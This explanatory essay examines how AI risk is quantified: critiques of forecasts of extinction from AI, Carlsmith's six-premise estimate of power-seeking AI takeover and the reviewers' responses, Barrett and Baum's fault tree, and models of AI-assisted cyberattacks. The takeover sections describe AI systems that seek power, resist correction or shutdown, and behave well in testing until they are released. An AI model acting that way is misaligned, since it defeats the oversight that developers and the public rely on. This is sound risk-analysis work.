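Mistakes can also enter when forecasts are reported. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct its first report on the panel, which presented the result of one question as an ordinary probability even though the question had asked panellists to predict how other panellists would answer.

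### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using these forecasts to justify restrictions on people who disagree, but not to the forecasts as research. They think neither past cases, nor theory, nor a forecaster's judgement can support a probability of extinction from AI well enough for that use.

People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in AI as Normal Technology that none of these is evidence about the main unknowns, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They accept that how well a reference class fits is a matter of degree. The psychologist Philip Tetlock has argued that even Greece's possible exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from a treaty or a forced change of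 currency. Extinction from AI resembles past events much less than a Greek exit would.

There is also no theory of AI from which to deduce a probability, as there is for asteroids. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power a human-level system would need by assuming that it is about as much as a brain uses. That assumption is shaky, and even if it were right, we could use it only to estimate when such a system might arrive, not whether people could control it.

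That leaves the forecaster's judgement, which a government might trust if the forecaster had a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor think a good record in geopolitics is little evidence of skill at forecasting human extinction from AI, just as someone who predicts elections well has no special authority on whether aliens will land next year. They also suspect the estimates are too high, because many people enter AI research believing it will change the world, and because the forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism. Averaging many forecasts will not remove a bias that most of the forecasters share. The short-range results support this point. Combining forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but both groups were wrong in the same direction about AI progress.

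They are less convincing when they say that, if forced to choose, they would trust superforecasters over AI experts because specialists usually forecast worse. The specialists were just as accurate as the superforecasters on the questions that have resolved, and more accurate on those about AI.

A reader commenting on the essay adds that policymakers need an estimate of what will happen without a policy. For an asteroid, astronomers can calculate the chance of impact if nobody intervenes. AI has no such baseline, because companies would try to make their systems controllable even without a policy, in order to sell them. Saeri and colleagues made a reasonable attempt by asking for one forecast under business as usual and another with "pragmatic mitigations", but each expert had to imagine what those mitigations were. Five risks stayed above 10% with mitigations. The researchers say that this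 "would be an unacceptable level under most risk-governance frameworks" and call for urgent action, though elsewhere they say that the figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. Narayanan and Kapoor object to this use of experts' beliefs to justify policy.

### Scoring rules and rare events

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that no track record could reveal that a forecaster exaggerates small risks. Their argument depends on how forecasts are scored. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Both scores are penalties, so lower is better, and both reward forecasters for reporting what they believe.

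| Forecast | Brier, event fails to happen | Brier, event happens | Log, event fails to happen | Log, event happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| 1 in a million | 0.000000000001 | 1.00 | 0.000001 | 13.8 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | infinite |

If the true probability is one in a million, a forecaster who says 1% is wrong by a factor of 10,000. The usual penalty for this mistake is 0.01 or 0.0001, depending on the scoring rule, which is too small to notice among the results of ordinary questions.

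In their example, two forecasters know the exact probability of every event, but the second never gives a forecast below 1%. They forecast separate sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The second forecaster misstates the probability only when it is below 1%, which is the case for one event in a hundred. On those events, the second forecaster's extra penalty averages about 0.0025 under the logarithmic score and 0.000033 under the Brier score. Averaged over all events, the extra penalty is a hundred times smaller, about 0.000025 and 0.00000033 respectively.

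Luck has a much larger effect. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1, so the average over N forecasts typically differs from its expected value by √(0.1/N). This difference shrinks to the size of the disadvantage when N is about 160 million for the logarithmic score and about 900 billion for the Brier score, which they round to 10⁸ and 10¹² forecasts. If the second forecaster's minimum is ε instead of 1%, these numbers grow as 1/ε⁴ and 1/ε⁶.

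The arithmetic is right, but the set-up makes the task much harder than necessary. Because the forecasters answer different questions, one may get an easier or luckier set. If both forecast the same events, their scores differ only on events whose true probability is below 1%, and most of the luck cancels out. About 100,000 forecasts are then enough under either score. Only about 1,000 of them concern such rare events, so an evaluator who asked only about those would need roughly 1,000 forecasts.

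Large exaggerations are even easier to detect. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% probability to each of 300 independent events that each have a true probability of one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen. If 1% had been right, the chance of seeing none would have been only 5%, so the forecasts would already look suspicious. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far when they call this kind of systematic exaggeration empirically undetectable.

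Even if a forecaster proved reliable on 1,000 rare bank failures, storms and coups, trusting their forecasts of extinction would still require assuming that the skill carries over to AI. The tournament had far fewer questions than that, 172 in all. The strong argument against these forecasts is that they have no reference class, meaning a set of similar past events from which to estimate the probability. The enormous numbers add less to this argument than they seem to.

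They also claim that scoring rules push estimates upwards. A forecaster who gives zero to something that then happens gets an infinite logarithmic penalty, which is a reason to avoid reporting zero. And someone who thinks 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% are equally likely to be correct will get the best score on average by reporting the mean, 0.37%, although the middle value is 0.1%. But 0.37% is the probability that person should give the event, and a planner would use it to calculate the expected loss, so reporting it is not evidence of bias.

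Their objection to reciprocal scoring is stronger. In experiments, it worked about as well as ordinary scoring on questions such as the effects of Covid policies, where effort brings people closer to the truth. Effort may not help much in forecasting extinction from AI. Future participants can also score well by repeating the medians that the tournament published.

### What the replies establish

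People who defend these forecasts say that stating probabilities as numbers reveals disagreements and contradictions. Suppose a sceptic puts extinction from AI at one in a million, gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that blacks out the United States for a day, and says that such an attack would raise her estimate of extinction to one in a thousand. Those answers cannot all be right, because a 1% chance of the attack multiplied by a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction after it gives 1 in 100,000, which is already ten times her stated total. No one would have noticed the contradiction if she had only used words such as "very unlikely".

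This is a benefit, but it doesn't answer the objection about legitimacy. A consistent set of beliefs can still be wrong, and a company that must stop releasing its models is entitled to ask why the government chose that set over another consistent one.

Defenders add that numbers let us follow how opinion changes. On Metaculus, the forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, while some newspapers were still predicting no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) does the same for AI by asking the panel again about a question from 2025. But no result will ever show whether a change of opinion about extinction was an improvement.

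Tracking can indirectly help with legitimacy. If sceptics and worriers agree beforehand on an observable event that would change their minds, and that event happens, a government can point to it when it acts. Narayanan and Kapoor accept a similar idea, that forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects are useful provided the outcomes are clear.

Another reply is that words hide the same judgements as numbers. When 23 NATO officers translated common expressions of likelihood into percentages, their answers varied widely. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer plain statements of concern to "pseudo-precise numbers", partly because readers interpret the numbers so differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her probability of doom was only 15%. Words would be no clearer than numbers, but that is no reason to accept a law based on either.

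Rejecting a high estimate also assumes a probability, and this is the reply that bears on legitimacy. Narayanan and Kapoor say that Khan's 15% is about a thousand times higher than what they would call optimistic, which implies that they would call an estimate optimistic only if it were about 0.015% or lower. They also say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. A reader asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk, and whether policies should also work well if the risk is high.

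They answer in a note that whoever wants to restrict freedom bears the burden of proof. That principle is respectable, but it settles less than they suggest, because a company that builds a dangerous system also imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it, and those people can demand reasons too. This objection doesn't make the 3% figure a justification for a ban, but a government can't treat inaction as the neutral choice and has to give reasons for it as well.

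People can make some decisions without agreeing on the probability of extinction from AI. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among existential risks. The superforecasters and the experts both gave AI the largest share, although their median forecasts of extinction from AI differed by a factor of eight.

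## Carlsmith's step-by-step estimate of AI takeover

Some researchers estimate the risk from AI by dividing the event into steps, estimating the probability of each and multiplying the results, which gives critics more to examine than a single number. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) used this method to estimate about a 5% chance that AI systems permanently take power from humanity by 2070. Joe Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy, a funder of research on AI risk, which invited outside reviewers to give their own estimates. These ranged from practically zero to more than 77%.

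### The six premises

Multiplying steps can give a probability for something that has never happened, provided that someone can estimate the steps. For three events the rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the exact chance that they all happen, provided each probability assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. Suppose A and B each have a 50% chance, and B happens whenever A does. The chance of both is then 50%, but someone who forgot the connection and multiplied 50% by 50% would get 25%.

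Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain from having power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. Power is useful for almost any goal, so a system like this with the wrong goals might try to get power and might resist anyone who tried to correct or stop it. Most accidents with technology don't involve this kind of resistance. Nuclear contamination, for example, is hard to clean up, but it doesn't act to prevent the cleanup.

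| Premise (by 2070) | Chance if the earlier ones hold | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
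| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith thought it would be hard to build a system that never sought power under any circumstances. It might be much easier to build one that behaved well in the situations it would actually meet, and ordinary testing should reveal many of the faults, so he gave the third premise only 40%. He gave the fourth a higher probability because it assumes that the third is true, and that companies are therefore under pressure to use systems they can't fully trust. He gave the fifth only 40% because a trillion dollars in damage, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, is still very far from the end of human control.

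In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the individual premises. Neither the earlier estimate nor the new one is comparable with the tournament's 3% estimate for extinction, because people could permanently lose power and still survive.

### How far the answer moves

The table below changes the probability of one premise at a time and leaves the others at Carlsmith's figures. The last premise starts at 95%, so it can rise by only five percentage points.

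| Premise changed | −20 points | −10 points | +10 points | +20 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible to build | 3.6% | 4.3% | 5.9% | 6.7% |
| Strong incentives | 3.9% | 4.5% | 5.8% | 6.4% |
| Safe systems much harder | 2.6% | 3.9% | 6.4% | 7.7% |
| $1 trillion of damage | 3.6% | 4.3% | 5.9% | 6.7% |
| Disempowerment | 2.6% | 3.9% | 6.4% | 7.7% |
| Existential catastrophe | 4.1% | 4.6% | 5.4% | 5.4% |
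| All six | 0.4% | 1.6% | 12.7% | 26% |

A 20-point change matters most for the premises that start at 40%, because 20 points is half of 40 but only a quarter of 80. No single change takes the answer below 2.6% or above 7.7%, but when all six premises change together, the highest answer is about 70 times the lowest. Carlsmith's test with low and high figures gave a range from about 1% to about 40%, and the central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on mood and on which considerations came to mind. The 5% is therefore too rough an estimate for the difference between 4% and 6% to matter.

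### What the reviewers answered

Carlsmith's *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021) summarises the probabilities given by twelve reviewers who allowed Open Philanthropy to publish their comments. Open Philanthropy later recommended a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment for a similar review by superforecasters. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023) reports their median probabilities. The table shows these medians, Carlsmith's original figures and those of five of the reviewers, all in per cent.

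| | Possible | Incentives | Safe much harder | $1 trillion damage | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Superforecasters | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 1 |
| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
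| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |

The highest estimate, more than 77%, came from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. The median of the twelve estimates is a little under 3%, and the mean is about 17%, mostly because Soares and Daniel Kokotajlo gave high estimates. Kokotajlo thought such systems would probably arrive by about 2030, and saw many ways the world might get no useful warning. David Thorstad wanted a better argument that capable systems would seek power, and doubted that humans could lose power permanently. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the last premise only 50%, because he thought systems beyond our control would probably have values close to ours, or possibly better ones.

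The superforecasters thought the first three premises had about a 42% chance of all being true, twice Carlsmith's figure. But if those three held, their medians imply only a 0.5% chance that the remaining premises were all true, compared with Carlsmith's 25%. So they mainly doubted that dangerous systems would do enormous damage and that humans would fail to recover from it, which comparing only the overall estimates would not have shown.

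Multiplying the superforecasters' median probabilities for the six premises gives 0.2%, while their overall estimate was 1%. The difference isn't necessarily a mistake, because the median forecaster may be a different person for each premise. Still, anyone quoting "the superforecasters' estimate" can choose between two figures that differ by a factor of five.

Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters. Carlsmith did not find their written arguments very persuasive and was unsure how much their record counts on questions about the distant future. Carlsmith adds that the last premise is largely a question of ethics. That is a good reason not to defer to forecasters on it, but replacing their 40% with 95% would raise the product only from 0.2% to 0.5%.

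### Whether multiplying makes the answer too low

Critics of the method call its main danger the multiple-stage fallacy. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on the Alignment Forum, illustrates it with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and put his overall chance at about 2%. By late March Trump had passed four of the six. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave him 75%. The low estimate in August may have been reasonable, and the more likely mistake was to assume that a candidate who had already passed four stages would still have only an even chance at the next.

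The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), thinks people make this mistake even when they know they should assume the earlier steps have happened. In his view, they imagine those steps coming true but keep most of the beliefs that made them seem unlikely.

Soares applies the objection to Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. People who want to seem reasonably uncertain tend to choose probabilities near 50% for each step. Multiplying six such figures gives about 1.6%, and multiplying three gives 12.5%, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two. Soares's own quick estimates, 77% with three steps and 69% with six, seem to show the same effect, and Soares acknowledges that they probably don't fully correct for it.

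Carlsmith had also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is only weak evidence against the objection, because Carlsmith was already used to the longer version and had tried to keep the two consistent.

The objection also works in the other direction. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes how an analyst can raise an estimate by listing many alternative routes to the same outcome. For example, an analyst might give each of ten independent routes a 5% chance because that seems modest, but together they imply a 40% chance that at least one occurs.

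Carlsmith replies that some events require several things to happen. Nobody would object to multiplying the chances of winning the lottery, being struck by lightning and being eaten by a shark to get the chance of all three. Stating a conclusion directly can also hide how much has to happen for it to be true. This is a good defence of the method, but it doesn't show that Carlsmith's particular figures are high enough. The best way to check them is to ask whether someone who learned that the first four premises were true would still give the fifth only 40%.

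Soares would give it a much higher probability. Soares argues that a system capable of a trillion dollars' worth of damage would need only slightly more ability to kill everyone, so the world is unlikely to get a warning of exactly that size. Soares also expects people to waste any warning, as Soares thinks they did with Covid, which cost about $10 trillion and did not lead to a ban on risky virus research. Carlsmith found the Covid example fairly convincing, and considered raising the probability of the fifth premise to allow for a stronger link with the fourth. But people reacted strongly to the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, which did much less damage, and Carlsmith expects that an AI attack that killed 50 million people would lead to research bans and perhaps threats of war.

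### Missing routes and prior opinions

The six premises describe one way to reach a catastrophe, so the product of their probabilities is a minimum for the total risk. A catastrophe might also happen because companies use a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of curiosity without a strong incentive. Carlsmith added one or two percentage points for such cases. The estimate excluded disasters in which people deliberately misuse AI.

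Soares thinks that dividing the problem this way favours survival, because the failure of any one of the six steps is enough to prevent catastrophe. He illustrates this by listing conditions for survival instead: humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy technical problem (75%) and a competent research community (60%), which leaves a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith answers that humanity might survive even if some of these conditions aren't met. He is right, and 22.5% is therefore too low, just as his own 5% estimate of catastrophe is too low because it leaves out alternative routes. Neither list is enough on its own to establish the risk, but anyone who accepts the figures in both has to explain why the results differ so much.

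The steps may also only divide up an opinion that the person already had. Carlsmith admits to spending most of the time with people who worry about AI. Ten reviewers gave separate figures for how hard it is to build safe systems and whether society could contain a dangerous one, and the correlation between the two is about 0.8. The first question is technical and the second is largely political, so a reviewer could easily be pessimistic about one and optimistic about the other. There may be a good reason for the correlation, such as a belief in sudden jumps in ability, which would make both problems worse. With only ten people, it could also be partly chance. But many of them seem to have brought a general level of optimism to every question.

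Kokotajlo's figures multiply to 44%, but the overall estimate was 65%. At least in that case, the total did not come from the steps.

### Ranges in place of single figures

Carlsmith gives each premise a single probability, but nobody knows these figures precisely, so an analyst can use a range for each premise instead. Suppose that each of the first five probabilities is equally likely to be 20 percentage points above or below Carlsmith's figure, and that the last stays at 95%. The products of the 32 possible combinations range from 0.5% to 25%.

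If the five errors are independent, the mean of the 32 products is still 5.1%, but the median is about 3.5%, and 23 of the 32 are below the mean. One or two low figures are enough to make a product small, so only a few products are large, and these raise the mean above the median. The gap widens when the possible values for a premise differ by factors of ten or a hundred, as the reviewers' did.

The errors may not be independent. If all five are high together or low together, the only possible products are 0.5% and 25%, and the mean rises to 12.6%. Correlated errors can therefore more than double the estimate without changing the average figure for any premise, which is a larger effect than any single 20-point change in the earlier table.

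The mean is the right figure for making a bet or calculating expected loss. Quoting the median as the probability of catastrophe would understate the analyst's own estimate of the danger.

The range is still useful if research could narrow it. If engineers found that safe systems are easy to build, a government could avoid precautions that would be worthwhile only if the risk were 25%. But the range has to describe something people can discover. If it only collects the opinions of reviewers who disagree, a low figure may be one reviewer's mistake, and it would be wrong to read it as the chance that we live in a safe world.

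### Barrett and Baum's fault tree

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, also divided an AI catastrophe into conditions, which they arranged in a fault tree, but they did not estimate the probabilities. They considered catastrophes from superintelligence, meaning AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. In their model, superintelligence arises when a first "seed" system repeatedly improves itself.

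The tree has two main branches, and a catastrophe requires both. On one branch, a superintelligence gains enough of an advantage to dominate the world. This happens only if such a system is possible, somebody builds the seed, and containment fails. On the other branch, the superintelligence uses its advantage to do harm. This happens only if humans fail to give it safe goals, it doesn't develop safe goals by itself, and nothing deters it. Preventing any one of these six conditions prevents a catastrophe by this route.

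Barrett and Baum connect the tree to actions people could take. Review boards could stop risky projects, but might miss ones that are secret or in other countries. Developers could confine a system, for instance by only letting it answer questions, or use other AI systems to keep it in check. Enhancing human abilities might help people keep up, but enhanced humans might also build something dangerous. Barrett and Baum treat each condition only as true or false because they thought estimating the probabilities rigorously would take much more research.

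An analysis without numbers avoids false precision and still shows where an intervention would have to work, but a funder can't use it to judge whether a million dollars would do more good spent on review boards or on confinement. Carlsmith's figures could in principle help, but they are so uncertain that they would seldom settle the choice.

The two models also define catastrophe differently. Barrett and Baum assume in their model that losing control to a superintelligence is not in itself catastrophic, while Carlsmith gives a 95% chance that permanent, unintended disempowerment is. Carlsmith's argument also does not depend on rapid self-improvement or on one system dominating the world, and many systems could take power between them. The same event could therefore count as a catastrophe in one model but not in the other.

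### Which premises recent evidence affects

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 bears most directly on the first two premises. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the tournament's superforecasters had thought very unlikely. Companies also sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks on a computer. These agents make Carlsmith's main alternative to the second premise, an economy that relies on specialised tools with no need to plan, less plausible.

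Raising both premises to 100% without changing the others would increase the estimate to 9.9%. Progress in AI therefore justifies a figure far above 10% only if it also raises the probabilities of the later premises. It might, because there is less time to make systems safe if they arrive early. Soares would have been much more hopeful if they were to arrive after 2070.

Safety tests bear on the third premise, but they are harder to interpret. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's premises as a series of related claims, including that some systems will know whether they are in training or in use. A system that knows this could behave well until its developers release it, so good test results would be less reassuring. Bad results don't automatically support the premise either, because if the developer can easily fix a fault that testers find, safe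 systems may not be much harder to build.

Harmful behaviour by agents already in use is relevant to the fourth premise, although no such incident has caused close to a trillion dollars of damage. How companies and governments respond to smaller incidents is evidence about the fifth premise, because it shows whether they learn from warnings. The sixth premise depends on what makes a future valuable, which no test of an AI system can settle.

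## A quantitative model of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Criminals and governments already use AI to break into computers, whereas no AI system has ever taken power from humanity. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases that the AI company Anthropic reported in 2025. In one, a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organisations in a month and demand ransoms of up to $500,000. In the other, a Chinese state-sponsored group used AI to carry out 80–90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign. Similar attacks were common before AI, and police forces, government agencies and security companies have collected data on them for years. An analyst can therefore start from a rough historical frequency and estimate how much AI changes it.

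### A method from nuclear engineering

Probabilistic risk assessment means breaking a possible disaster into smaller events, estimating the probability of each and combining the estimates. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a later report on an expert workshop, traces its first large-scale use to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. The study combined fault trees, which work backwards from a disaster such as damage to the reactor core, with event trees. An event tree starts from an initial fault, such as a loss of coolant, and branches forwards depending on whether each safety system works.

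An engineer can list a power station's components and look up how often they fail. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that nobody can take a modern AI system apart in this way, and that it may fail in ways that no diagram includes. This is less of a problem for cyberattacks, because the analyst can divide the attack into stages, instead of dividing up the AI, and estimate how much an AI would help the attacker at each one.

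### The six steps

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) set out a six-step method for doing this in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) then applied it in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*.

The first step is to choose scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a type of attack. The initial lists allow 560 combinations. The model uses nine of them, ranging from amateur phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into handing over money or access) to espionage by the most capable states. The selection favoured attacks that were already common and that AI seemed likely to help with.

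The second step is to build a model of each scenario:

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Most attacks have several stages and fail if any stage fails, so the team multiplies the probabilities of success at each stage, as Carlsmith did with the probabilities of the six premises.

Third, they estimate every factor for a world in which attackers have no useful AI, mostly from records of the previous two or three years. An outside specialist reviews each of these baselines. To test whether these reviews catch mistakes, the team falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but the team tested only one reviewer.

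The fourth step links the model to tests of AI ability. The team used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which contains 40 real software flaws from programmes that reward people for finding them. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and picked five from each test.

Fifth, they ask experts how likely an attacker would be to get through a particular stage if a given task were the hardest that the attacker's AI could solve. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. The experts then discuss their answers and estimate again. The process is slow because a single scenario requires 50 estimates from each expert in each round. The team approached 43 specialists and nine agreed to take part, so human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, attacks on small companies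 with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. For the other eight scenarios, the team had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts, and a human specialist looked for implausible answers.

In the last step, the team turns each answer into a probability distribution. A computer draws one value for every factor, multiplies the values together and repeats this many times to produce a range of expected yearly losses. Each repetition uses a single expert's answers for every factor, which preserves any tendency of an expert to be pessimistic about several factors at once.

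### An invented example

Suppose 100 criminal groups each attempt 20 attacks a year. An attack must pass three stages, with chances of 40%, 50% and 25%, so 5% of attempts succeed. AI raises the first two chances to 50% and 60%, so 7.5% of attempts succeed. It also attracts new groups, speeds up their work and helps them choose richer victims.

| | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
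| Groups | 100 | 120 | × 1.2 |
| Attempts per group | 20 | 25 | × 1.25 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 7.5% | × 1.5 |
| Loss per success | $200,000 | $240,000 | × 1.2 |
| Expected yearly loss | $20 million | $54 million | × 2.7 |

No single factor rises by more than half, but the expected loss nearly triples. The model can also help defenders choose a defence. Cutting attackers' chance of success at the last stage from 25% to 10% would reduce the expected loss to $21.6 million, nearly back to its original level, even though AI gave attackers no help at that stage.

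The experts' ranges matter as well as their best guesses. Suppose the loss per attack is most likely $240,000 but could be anywhere from $100,000 to $1 million. For quantities like this, Murray and colleagues use a distribution with

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

The mean is then about $343,000, and the expected yearly loss rises to $77 million although the most likely value has not changed.

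These are average losses, and the range around them reflects the experts' uncertainty about the average, not how much losses vary from year to year. An average loss of $20 million a year could mean 100 attacks a year that cost $200,000 each, or one attack a century that costs $2 billion. A government preparing for a catastrophe needs to know which, and Murray and colleagues recommend modelling the extreme cases separately.

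### What the cyber models estimated

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of October 2025 raised the expected loss above the baseline. The increase was largest for phishing by amateurs, because the simulated experts rated AI as already good at writing personal messages and gathering information about targets. The best results then were 55% of the tasks on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. AI has improved a great deal since, so these estimates no longer describe current systems. Murray and colleagues also modelled an AI that could do every task they selected from the two tests, and the estimated losses were considerably higher still.

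Neither amateurs nor professionals consistently gained more from AI. No single factor explained most of the increases across the scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the main cause, partly because the simulated experts thought more attempts would make attackers easier for police to detect. There was no clear sign that ransomware groups would move from small companies to large ones. The evidence was mixed for attacks on infrastructure.

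The expected loss fell in two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts thought that the AI of the time might slow skilled attackers down or mislead them. But some baseline ranges stretched a long way in one direction, and the simulated experts often replaced them with narrower, more even ones, which also lowered the expected loss. In the invented example, replacing the range of $100,000 to $1 million with one of $100,000 to $380,000 would lower the mean from $343,000 to $240,000 without changing the most likely value. Part of the apparent benefit to the victims may therefore come from the way Claude answers questions about uncertainty.

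The ransomware scenario for small companies allows a direct comparison of human and simulated experts. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so if two factors are each 70% lower, the total is about one eleventh as large. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total loss was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

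The humans were not necessarily right. One gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. But the humans' uncertainty grew as the AI became more capable, which is reasonable, whereas the simulated experts' uncertainty followed no clear pattern.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, but think the results can help people set priorities. The broad finding that AI increases losses from most of these attacks seems reliable enough for that, but the size of the increase is much less certain. The models assume that attackers can use AI without restrictions and that defenders do not respond with new measures, and both assumptions raise the estimates.

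### Networks and bands

Jackson and colleagues propose deciding whether an AI system has become too dangerous by calculating the probability of an unacceptable outcome. Companies usually set a fixed level of ability as their threshold, often in vague terms such as "meaningful" assistance to attackers. Jackson and colleagues would calculate the probability with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each variable has a probability that depends on the variables linked to it. Murray and colleagues also use such networks, mainly to multiply the probabilities of the stages of one attack. Jackson and colleagues propose a broader network that also covers defences, the availability of AI tools and trends in crime.

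Suppose analysts see a 30% chance that a new AI model can write far more convincing fraudulent messages than earlier ones. They put the chance of a surge in fraud within a year at 60% if it can and 20% if it can't. The overall chance of a surge is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 32%. If tests then confirm the ability, the chance rises to 60%, which would cross a threshold of 50%. If a surge instead happens before anyone has tested the model, the chance that the model has the ability rises from 30% to 0.18 / 0.32, or 56%.

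Filling in a realistic network is much harder. A yes-or-no variable that depends on ten others of the same kind needs 1,024 probabilities, and there would be data for very few of them. Jackson and colleagues use phishing as their example because it is one of the most common ways attackers get into a victim's systems. They warn that industry reports may exaggerate such threats to sell security products. In one experiment they cite, 54% of people clicked on links in messages that an AI had researched and written, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. Human specialists did about as well as the AI. The gain from AI therefore depends on whether the attacker would otherwise have hired a specialist or sent the same crude message to everyone. Recorded phishing attacks roughly quadrupled between spring 2020 and spring 2025, but it is unclear from that count how much of the rise AI caused.

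Even a perfect network could not determine where to set the threshold. Jackson and colleagues think society should decide that, and they note that the people exposed to the risk have little control over the companies that create it.

Wisakanto and colleagues try to avoid false precision by placing likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as powers of ten. Assessors trace how an AI system's abilities, knowledge and available tools could each lead to harm, and also work backwards from possible harms. They record their evidence and assumptions, and a workbook combines their estimates into a report card. The method should uncover more dangers than a short list of familiar attacks would, though Murray and colleagues worry that it could produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

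Bands make it easier to agree on an estimate, but they can hide important changes. In the invented example, AI raises the expected loss from $20 million to $54 million. Both figures fall between $10 million and $100 million, so an assessment in powers of ten would show no change. Bands are probably better for a first survey of unfamiliar dangers, while Murray and colleagues' method is probably better for comparing defences against an attack that people already understand.

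### What the workshop found

European guidance now asks developers of the most advanced AI to model its risks with "state of the art" methods, but specialists disagree on what those are. Jackson and colleagues' workshop report draws on a meeting of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Its authors include people who worked on each of the three methods above, so they are often criticising their own work.

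The factors in a model tend to be correlated, because an AI that is good at one stage of an attack is probably good at others. Most models treat the factors as independent, which can understate the chance of the worst case much more than it understates the average. Suppose AI has a 50% chance of doubling the number of attempts per year from 2,000 to 4,000, and a 50% chance of doubling the success rate from 5% to 10%. If the two are independent, the average is 225 successful attacks a year, with a 25% chance of the worst case, 400. If they always happen together, the average rises only to 250, but the chance of the worst case doubles to 50%.

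Murray and colleagues allow for some of this by making the factors depend on AI test scores and by using one expert's answers at a time. They do not allow for the likelihood that more people will attempt an attack if it succeeds more often. Adding every such link would take a lot of work, because a model with five factors has 10 pairs and a model with ten has 45. Each link's strength would also be uncertain, which could outweigh the benefit of including it.

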